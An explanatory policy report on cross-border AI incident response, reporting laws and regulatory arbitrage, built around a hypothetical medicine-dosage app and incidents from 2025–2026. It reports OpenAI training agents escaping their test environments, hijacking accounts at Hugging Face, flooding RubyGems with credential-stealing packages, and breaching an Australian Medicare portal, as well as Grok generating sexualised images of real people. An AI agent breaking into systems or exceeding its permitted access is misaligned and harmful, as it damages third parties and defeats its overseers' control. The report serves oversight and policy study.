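# International AI incident response and the movement of AI harms to weakly regulated jurisdictions

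## What are AI incident response and forum shopping?

AI incident response is the work of noticing suspected harm from an artificial intelligence system, stopping it, repairing the damage and keeping it from happening again. Forum shopping is an older legal term for choosing a court or country because its rules suit the chooser. The two are connected because AI services cross borders easily, while the duty to report a failure and the power to stop it remain mostly national.

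In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A trains a language model, a program that answers questions in ordinary text, and runs it on servers rented from a data-centre company in country B. A firm in country C pays for access to the model and uses it to build a phone app that advises parents about children's medicines. Most of the app's users live in country D. After the developer updates the model, the app still answers correctly in English but sometimes gives the wrong dose of a common fever medicine when a parent asks in D's main language, and children in D fall ill.

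### Incident, hazard and near miss

Definitions usually start from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Use includes misuse, so the poisonings in D would be an incident even if the parents had ignored the app's instructions.

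An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The faulty update is a hazard as soon as the developer releases it, before any child has taken a wrong dose. Perset and Aranda also count near misses, "events that could have led to an AI incident", as hazards. If a pharmacist in D spots the wrong dose on a parent's phone and corrects it, that is a near miss.

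Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead count near misses as incidents and use "harm event" for cases where damage followed. Under this definition, a reporting system can accept the pharmacist's report of a near miss rather than waiting for the hospital to report harm.

The OECD paper also grades incidents by severity. A serious AI incident involves harm such as a death or serious damage to health, and an AI disaster disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. Small incidents can add up to a serious one. Statutes set their own thresholds, such as the "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act and the "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53.

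It also matters whether the AI system was the target or the cause of the harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on an AI system, such as theft of the model or tampering with its data, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Security teams have decades of practice with break-ins, but in May 2026 NIST was still planning its guidance for malfunctions like the one in the dosage app.

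### From detection to learning

Public debate about AI incidents tends to focus on reporting, which is easily confused with response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the two. Reporting is a formal notice, usually sent one way from a company to an authority after the event. Response, in the Forum's narrower sense, means containing the incident and recovering from it, in real time and among several parties. The Forum warns against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". As an industry body for the companies that train the most capable models, it has reasons to be wary of reporting mandates. The warning is still sound, because notifying an official in C does not change what the app tells a parent in D.

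Cybersecurity has a standard model of incident response. Guidance finalised in April 2025 divides it into detection, response and recovery, and uses lessons from all three to improve prevention (NIST, 2025). For the dosage app, it is useful to distinguish seven stages: detection, reporting, assessment, containment, repair, investigation and learning. These overlap in practice, and containment in particular should not wait until the paperwork is finished.

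The first step is detection, which is hard here because nobody sees the whole event. A doctor in D treats a child for an overdose and may never hear about the app. The firm in C stores the conversation but does not know that the child went to hospital. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025, describes this problem as general across the industry. Developers understand the model, the businesses that deploy it see its effects, and confidentiality clauses typically keep each from the other's data. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found a related class of incidents in which the developer can observe the dangerous event, such as a model helping with a weapon, but cannot see the harm that follows outside its systems. The developer in A is in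 a worse position because even the dangerous event is hard to spot when a wrong dose looks like any other answer.

Anyone who suspects the app then needs to know whom to tell. Wei and Heim argue that where knowledge is scattered, a reporting system should take reports from many kinds of people. Their example is collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. By one estimate, 91% of these are reported to the aviation regulator, mostly through one central system but also through at least ten others. For the app, that would mean taking reports from doctors, pharmacists and parents as well as from the firm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which concerns threats to national security, would require an AI company to notify its government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that officials can coordinate an emergency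 response. Under a purely national version of such a rule, the firm would have to notify C, but nobody would have to notify D.

Assessment means deciding whether AI caused the harm, how bad it is and who else needs to know. Escalation means passing an incident from national handling to international coordination. Gomez and colleagues propose a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether to discard a case, alert other countries, or escalate. One criterion asks whether containment requires international coordination. Another groups cases with a common root cause, because each may look trivial alone. For example, a single overdose in D looks like a parent's mistake, but forty in the month after the same update do not. When the team tried the flowchart on ten incidents, it worked reliably for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause but was hard to apply to harms that build up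 gradually. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that a trigger is useful only if someone in the process has the data to tell that it has been met.

Somebody then has to stop the harm. Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*, a presentation from Japan's AI Safety Institute, measures readiness by observability, the ability to find what went wrong and where, and controllability, the ability to isolate and stop only the affected parts while people take over their work. The firm in C could do this by switching off only the dosage advice and sending parents to a pharmacist. The developer could restore the previous version of the model. The data-centre company could shut down the servers, but that would also cut off every other customer of the model. None of these measures would be enough if the model were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained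 parameters and run a copy. The developer could publish a correction but could not withdraw copies already downloaded.

Repair includes protecting the children as well as fixing the software. Parents who were given a wrong dose for their child need to be warned, and only the firm in C knows who they are. Investigators then have to establish whether the fault lay in the base model, in fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task), or in the way the firm built its app. As The Future Society's summary points out, each company can plausibly blame another when they cannot see each other's records.

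Learning is the stage that helps people who were never part of the incident, such as customers of a different firm that built a similar app on the same model, but progress on it has been slow. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies and governments have not shared records as the project had hoped. A candid account of what went wrong can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the companies that understand a failure best are reluctant to write it down. Wei and Heim found a similar tension across nine safety-critical industries, where few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports.

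### Records, switches and legal authority

In the invented case, the evidence, the means of stopping the model and the authority to give orders are spread across countries, whereas in a purely domestic accident they would all be in one.

| Country | Who is there | What records they hold | What they can stop | Whom the government can readily compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | Training and test results; history of model versions | The update, or the firm's access to the model | The developer |
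| B | Data-centre company | Server and traffic logs | The servers, with everything on them | The data-centre company |
| C | App firm | Parents' questions and the app's answers | The app or one function, everywhere or only in D | The app firm |
| D | Children, parents, hospitals | Medical records, screenshots | Local access to the app, imperfectly | Hospitals, network operators, local branches of app stores |

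The details would vary with the contracts. For example, some developers keep copies of the conversations that pass through their models, and some promise not to. But arrangements like this are common, and they leave D with the most reason to act but the least power to do so. Each of the other three governments could order a company on its own territory to stop the harm, but has less reason to because the injured child is not in its country.

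The experts may work in yet another office. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on them. Most have no enforcement powers because, according to The Future Society's summary, developers give them early access voluntarily, and a power to punish would undermine that relationship. So even in A, the officials best able to interpret the developer's test results may be unable to demand them.

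### Making rules for conduct abroad and enforcing them there

International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. D's parliament can pass a law requiring any company whose AI injures someone in D to report the injury within days, wherever the company is based. The fact that brings a company under a law is called a connecting factor. In this example it is the place of the harm, but other laws use the company's seat or its sales in the country. A law that applies to foreign companies or to conduct abroad has extraterritorial reach, and international law tolerates a good deal of it.

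International law permits far less when officials try to act on foreign soil. The classic case began in 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, struck a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey had broken no rule by applying its law to the collision. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey could act because the officer had come ashore. By the same logic, D's inspectors cannot enter a data centre in B and copy the disks.

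D's options at home depend on the companies' assets and income there. It can fine a local branch, freeze a bank account or shut the app out of its market. A firm that earns a large share of its income in D will probably obey without D needing foreign help, but one that earns little there may leave. For anything more, D has to ask other countries for help. Foreign courts will often enforce a judgment that awards damages to an injured family, but courts in many countries have traditionally refused to collect another state's fines.

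### Three meanings of forum shopping

In its original legal meaning, forum shopping is a claimant's choice of where to sue. The families in D might sue at home, in C, or in A, where the developer keeps its money. They might prefer A because its courts award higher damages or make companies hand over internal documents. Judges sometimes decline such a case because they think it belongs elsewhere, but choosing a court this way is not inherently abusive. A lawsuit in A may bring out test records that D's regulator has no power to demand.

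In debates about AI, forum shopping more often refers to a company choosing a lenient regulator, which economists and lawyers also call regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri's *AI regulation* models this as a simple game in which a government regulates, companies either adapt their products or try to evade the rules through arbitrage, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. United Nations University warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a less restrictive country. Whether moving helps a developer depends on the connecting factor. If A starts to require audits of every model trained on its territory, a developer can avoid them by training in B. Training in B would not avoid a law in D that applies wherever the harm occurs, though it might make that law harder to enforce.

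Harm displacement is different because it needs no intention. Suppose D orders the firm to withdraw the app and the firm complies by geoblocking, which means switching the service off only for users who appear to be in D. The app keeps giving the wrong dose in neighbouring E, where people speak the same language, and the harm grows as more parents there install it. No company has moved or chosen a regulator, and the firm may believe it has dealt with the problem.

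People who confuse arbitrage with displacement tend to misread the evidence. A developer that moves to B for cheap electricity has not engaged in arbitrage, even if B's rules are weak. Poisonings in E are displacement whatever the firm intended. The remedies also differ, because aligned rules might keep the developer from moving, but E needs D to warn it.

### The two claims

The case for international cooperation rests on the claims that incident response works only if many countries take part and share infrastructure, and that without such participation, developers and harms move to places with weaker rules. In the discussion that The Future Society summarised, most participants favoured cross-border infrastructure. The summary states that without harmonisation, companies can exploit regulatory arbitrage and incidents can fall through gaps between jurisdictions. Other participants doubted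 that countries with different tolerance for risk and different capacities could agree on common standards. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), Berkman Klein Center's notice of a later report from The Future Society, makes the first claim too, stating that damage from general-purpose AI "does not respect borders" and that existing mechanisms are inadequate. These judgements come from specialists, many of whom work on building such a system, and need to be tested against cases.

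The response may need fewer countries than "many" suggests. D needs help from only one of A, B and C to stop the harm at its source, and a way to pass on a warning so that E is protected. This takes less than a worldwide regulator, and some current proposals are similarly modest. In October 2026, The Future Society wrote that governments need the ability to detect and respond to incidents at home, plus dedicated channels for warning each other. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* offers countries a common way to report incidents while leaving each free to decide how it responds. This is called interoperability, which means that national systems can exchange and use each other's reports without having identical laws.

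The claim about movement covers both developers relocating and harms spreading, and either can happen without the other. Developers might stay close to their staff, investors and customers while harms still spread to countries that nobody has warned. In the invented case, the wrong doses reach E although no company has moved.

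## What happened when AI harms crossed borders in 2025 and 2026?

The main cross-border incidents of 2025 and 2026 differed from the invented case of the dosage app, in which the country where children fell ill had the most reason to act and the least power to do so. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, every government could see the harm, but it was difficult to make the company stop. AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into the company Hugging Face, and others contained the attack before OpenAI noticed it. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. Australia had the power to close the security hole, but OpenAI did not tell it about the breach for almost three months.

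### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and offers it on X, the social network Musk also controls. In December 2025, users discovered that Grok would "undress" real people in photographs they uploaded. Grok was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of children, according to *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an essay on the American law and national security website Just Security. One widely reported estimate put the peak at about 6,700 an hour.

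Grok posted many of these images publicly on X, where victims, journalists and regulators could see them. So governments did not need to warn each other about Grok, and several acted within days. Their measures differed greatly in what they could achieve.

| Authority | What it did in early 2026 | What the measure could achieve by itself |
|---|---|---|
| India | Demanded compliance reports from X (2 January) | Information about X's safeguards |
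| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve internal documents about Grok (8 January) | Evidence for a later case |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok (10 and 11 January) | Less access inside the two countries |
| Britain | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act (12 January) | A penalty, after a long procedure |
| California | The attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter (16 January) | A lawsuit in xAI's home state |
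| France | Prosecutors widened an existing inquiry and searched X's Paris offices (3 February) | Evidence and possible criminal charges |
| Brazil | The chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action | A lawsuit in a large market |

US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, and 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools under the AI Act.

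Only the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia took effect immediately. They stopped many people there from using Grok, but a user anywhere else could still upload a photograph of a woman in Jakarta and post the image Grok made from it. The investigations could lead to fines or charges, but too late to affect the first weeks, when Grok was producing the most images.

xAI brought in its own restrictions in steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which left the function in place for anyone willing to pay. On 14 January X announced two more restrictions, which differed in territorial scope. One stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and it applied to all users worldwide. The other stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in countries where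 such images are illegal. X enforced this one by geoblocking. The result fits the definition of harm displacement, since the harm could continue wherever no law forbade it, although xAI had not moved anywhere.

Neither restriction worked reliably at first. In mid-January, Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it did so in 45 of 55 attempts. Later that month it did so in 29 of 43, even though the reporters often told it the person pictured had not consented. By then Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such pictures. The restrictions therefore did more to limit what the public saw on X than what a determined user could make in private. Malaysia nevertheless lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X had promised safeguards.

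Just Security calls the episode "a clear failure of infrastructure rather than political will". It argues that so many authorities acted so quickly that concern was clearly not lacking, but each could act only within its own borders, and no diplomatic channel existed for a rapid joint response. xAI could therefore do no more than each country's law required. The essay concludes that nobody could have stopped the images without effective coordination between countries.

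The facts support only part of this. xAI's worldwide limit on editing went further than a country-by-country minimum, and the company adopted it under uncoordinated pressure. Governments probably did have a channel for the gravest images. The essay mentions the round-the-clock contact network under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, but treats it as too narrow to matter much. That convention covers child sexual abuse material, and the United States, Britain, France and Brazil all belong to it. The network helps police secure evidence abroad but cannot make a company redesign a product, so it would not have ended the episode, though it does show that the missing element was not a means of contact.

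xAI is also headquartered in California, where the attorney general can sue it without foreign help, and the US federal government could have acted too. The Just Security essay lists letters from senators but no federal order. It acknowledges that American free-speech law makes regulating content difficult, but replies that no country protects child abuse images as speech. That answers the legal objection well, but it makes federal inaction look more like a lack of will. Elsewhere the essay attributes the differences between countries to "not only legal culture but political will", which is hard to reconcile with its verdict.

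The verdict is more persuasive about bargaining. Because xAI faced many separate demands under separate laws, it could answer some of them with geoblocking. If the same governments had jointly demanded a worldwide restriction by a single date, switching the function off country by country would have satisfied none of them. The essay's proposed rapid response network would mainly exchange incident data, but in January 2026 the governments already had the data they needed.

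### The compromise of Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been training experimental models to work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. In July 2026, some of these agents got out of their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike Grok's images, which everyone could see, the agents' actions were at first hidden even from OpenAI. OpenAI had not intended the break-in and had not released the models to anyone. The OECD definition still covers the event because it includes harm from an AI system's development as well as from its use.

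According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report, researchers who reviewed the activity found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and searched the site for weaknesses as early as May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. One sign came on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company revoked the credentials that the agents had compromised, but it did not yet know that the problem extended beyond its own network.

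The attack on Hugging Face then went on for days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat and the FBI had received an alert. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) puts the delay at a week. The first alert to a government therefore cannot have come from OpenAI.

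OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some of its credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them in the break-in. Until that conversation, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had evidence of misbehaving agents, but OpenAI had not connected the two. The Future Society's experts had described the same division of knowledge between developers and the businesses that use their models. Hugging Face was not a customer in that sense, so no contract gave it a reason to expect an attack from OpenAI.

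The press accounts name only one authority that might have wanted to know, the FBI. It declined to comment when Combs (2026) covered the story on 23 July in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* By then, OpenAI had disclosed the incident and critics were asking for more transparency. Further details came out slowly. OpenAI gave its talk in early August and published a technical report on 26 August, and the activity in May became public only on 16 September.

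Containing the attack required no foreign help, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, where the FBI has jurisdiction. Other countries still had an interest in hearing about it, because developers everywhere download models from Hugging Face and the agents might have broken into other organisations too. By late July, OpenAI and the FBI both had reason to suspect further break-ins. A warning could have led other governments to search their own records for similar intrusions, and Australia might have found one that was already several weeks old.

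An earlier AI incident, in May 2026, affected RubyGems, the public repository from which programmers download packages for the Ruby programming language. The European Union received no report of it. Whether or not EU law required one, the EU had reason to want a report here too, because software companies in every member state use packages like these. EU and national officials who haven't heard about an incident have no reason to tell those companies to check what they have installed.

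### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack eventually exposed the Australian breach, because it led OpenAI to review its agents' earlier actions. The breach happened in June, when an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI said such tasks train models to find and interpret public information (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). When the model had trouble finding the figures, it took unauthorised steps.

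Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by Australia's professional association for technology workers, gives a chronology based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June (18 June in California), it gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a federal agency, runs the portal. OpenAI later said the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had seen any individual's medical records.

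OpenAI's agents also reached the systems of three other Australian bodies, with less serious results. At the New South Wales crime statistics office, they obtained technical information about the website and its configuration. At Victoria's health department, they used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings, and OpenAI was unsure how much of this the department had meant to keep private. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they downloaded material that seems to have been public, and they tried but failed to get past access controls. Those failed attempts were close to a near miss, a type of event that would go unreported under a rule that covers only actual harm.

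OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company wrote to Services Australia at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after recording it. The message went to an inbox where the public can report security weaknesses. Acting prime minister Richard Marles said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting.

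OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), its public apology of 28 September, explains that the company delayed its report because it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now thought that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the delay, the report was inaccurate. In its five-paragraph email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but less than three weeks later its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The error matters because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has little reason to replace them.

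The email then moved slowly through the Australian government:

- **11 September:** Services Australia's security team found the email at 2.12 in the afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September:** After a weekend, the team began to verify OpenAI's claim, and the agency's head of information security gave other technology executives a first warning.
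- **15 September:** The team confirmed that the vulnerability was real. The agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence.
- **19 September:** Nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute.
- **22 September:** Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details, although the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its original email.

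Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. The released messages show that government staff had worried OpenAI might announce it first. When a company and a government are both preparing announcements, each has reasons to withhold information from the other, and an incident channel has to work despite that.

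Unlike country D in the dosage case, Australia was able to remove the danger but did not know about it. The agent had finished its task months earlier, but the flaw in the portal remained, and anyone else might have found and used it. Only Australia could repair the flaw, and it began within days of reading OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, the repair could have started four weeks sooner.

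### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a review the day after Albanese's speech. The review's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties, escalation between agencies, the obligations of AI companies, criminal law and the security of government networks. They also linked the review to Australia's efforts to set common international standards for reporting safety incidents. PM&C worked with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, so agencies whose conduct was in question helped to assess it.

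PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* was fairly critical of both the government and OpenAI. It judged the timing and method of the company's disclosure "inadequate" but described its later cooperation as constructive. According to the review, the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but unsuited to a new kind of event, in which a well-known company's software had broken in without anyone intending it. Staff were unsure whether the incident was new in kind, so nobody considered its wider policy implications early on. Services Australia's technical checks between 14 and 15 September were right for an ordinary vulnerability report, but the procedures had no step for asking whether the sender of the report mattered as much as the flaw.

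The review made 18 recommendations, several of which concern relations with AI companies abroad. It recommended that officials consider a mandatory, time-limited duty to report AI safety incidents, including cases where an agent misbehaves without causing a breach. It also recommended that the government exchange staff and technical information with the leading developers and encourage them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. Because enforcement abroad is limited, having some of the companies' people and assets in Australia is meant to give the government more leverage over them.

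The review suggested a criminal "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Traditional hacking offences fit this case badly because they generally depend on a person's intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

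The government published the recommendations on 10 November, accepted all 18 and said it had begun to carry them out. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plan for a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The AI Safety Institute would test the models. Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

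None of this immediately created a duty to report. Officials were asked to consider time limits for reporting, but the recommendations set no rule or starting date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027, and until then Australia depends largely on OpenAI's promises. The company has tightened network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that new measures would prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI also admitted there that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

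### Which failures were international?

The Medicare breach is the easiest of these episodes to analyse because the released emails give exact dates. By the time the prime minister's office had heard of the breach, 92 days had passed. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded what its agent had done. For another 29, the company knew but did not tell Australia. During the last nine, the news was moving through the Australian government to the prime minister's office.

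An international channel would not have helped during the first 54 days, because nobody had any information to send. Closer monitoring of agents at OpenAI might have shortened that period, as might better monitoring at Services Australia, which apparently did not notice the intrusion into its own server.

The next 29 days are harder to judge. OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation, so a better contact address probably would not have made it write sooner, though a legal deadline might have. A link between governments could also have helped if OpenAI had told US officials in August and they had told Canberra. But it does not seem safe to assume that the company would report promptly at home, or that US officials would give a foreign government embarrassing news about an American developer before the developer was ready to disclose it.

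A designated contact point would have helped most in the final nine days. If OpenAI had known of an emergency contact for AI incidents that was staffed at all hours, its message would not have waited for a daily check and then a weekend. Australia can set up such a contact without any other country's agreement, although developers would find it easier to use if every country had one and listed it in the same place. The contact would also have to pass messages on to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is the natural Australian member of any international network of such institutes. The institute was among the last to hear, so foreign institutes that contacted it in the week after OpenAI's email would have learned nothing.

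In the Hugging Face incident, the main failures were inside OpenAI, which had weeks of warning signs and still found out after the FBI did. Better cross-border channels might have limited what followed. If governments had received a general warning in late July that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into outside systems, Services Australia would have had a reason to examine its portal about six weeks before OpenAI's email. This is the strongest case for a cross-border channel in any of the episodes, and a short message sent to many countries at once would have been enough. The missing report about RubyGems also supports the case for such a channel, though more weakly.

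The Grok case was different because governments had all the information they needed and xAI could have stopped the images at any time. Better channels between governments could have helped them agree on what to demand of xAI, and a joint demand from several large markets would have been harder to answer with geoblocking. But they would still have had to agree, and in January 2026 they were seeking different things. Indonesia wanted Grok off its networks, the European Commission wanted documents kept, and India wanted reports. The federal government of the United States, where xAI has its headquarters, had issued no order.

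## What must be reported, to whom, and where do the laws leave gaps?

OpenAI's agents attacked or broke into other organisations' systems in May, June and July 2026, but no AI law in force at the time clearly required the company to report any of these incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, in which its agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach.

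Two reporting laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, already applied to OpenAI. New York and Illinois have enacted similar duties that start on 1 January 2027. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI only in China and the EU, so there is little experience of how any of these laws work.

| Law and start date | Companies covered | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | May officials pass reports abroad? |
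|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred, or the AI Office | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
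| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice (August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Commission and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | No provision for it |
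| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | Probably, to "other governmental entities" |
| Illinois, SB 315 (January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, as in California | No provision for it |
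| China, generative AI rules (August 2023) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Illegal content | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | The competent authorities | No provision for it |

China's rules have a different purpose from the others. According to Wei and Heim, they require services to give users a channel for reporting problems and to report illegal content to the government. They cover only services for the public, so an agent that a company was still training would fall outside them. China's general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, also require network operators to report larger incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. A break-in by an AI agent could qualify, but it would be reported as a security failure of the network the agent entered.

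### When the European duties begin

The AI Act has two reporting duties because it separates AI systems from AI models. A model is essentially a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is a model set up for some use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 73 sets out the duty for high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns.

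Those warnings are still some way off. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to systems embedded in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association. Because Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, its deadlines will in practice begin on the same dates. If regulators classed the dosage app as a medical device, the firm would have no duty under Article 73 until August 2028 to report the poisoning of a child in France.

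Even then, Article 73 will be a poor source of warnings about harm outside the EU. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the rule that providers must report to the authorities of the member state "where that incident occurred". The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official consolidated text, makes the AI Office the recipient in some cases. But if the app poisons children only in country D, outside the EU, the incident occurred in no member state. On its face, the article then requires no report, even if the firm sells the same app to parents in France.

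The postponement did not affect Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office wherever the incident happened, so Article 55 is better suited to cross-border cases than Article 73. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, after all three OpenAI incidents.

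### Harm thresholds in the American laws

California's law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started to. They must report critical safety incidents, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides into four categories:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
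- **Catastrophe:** harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI interprets the catastrophe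 category as covering only harm on that scale. If that is correct, a developer that learned its model had helped someone make a chemical weapon that injured 40 people would have no duty to report it.

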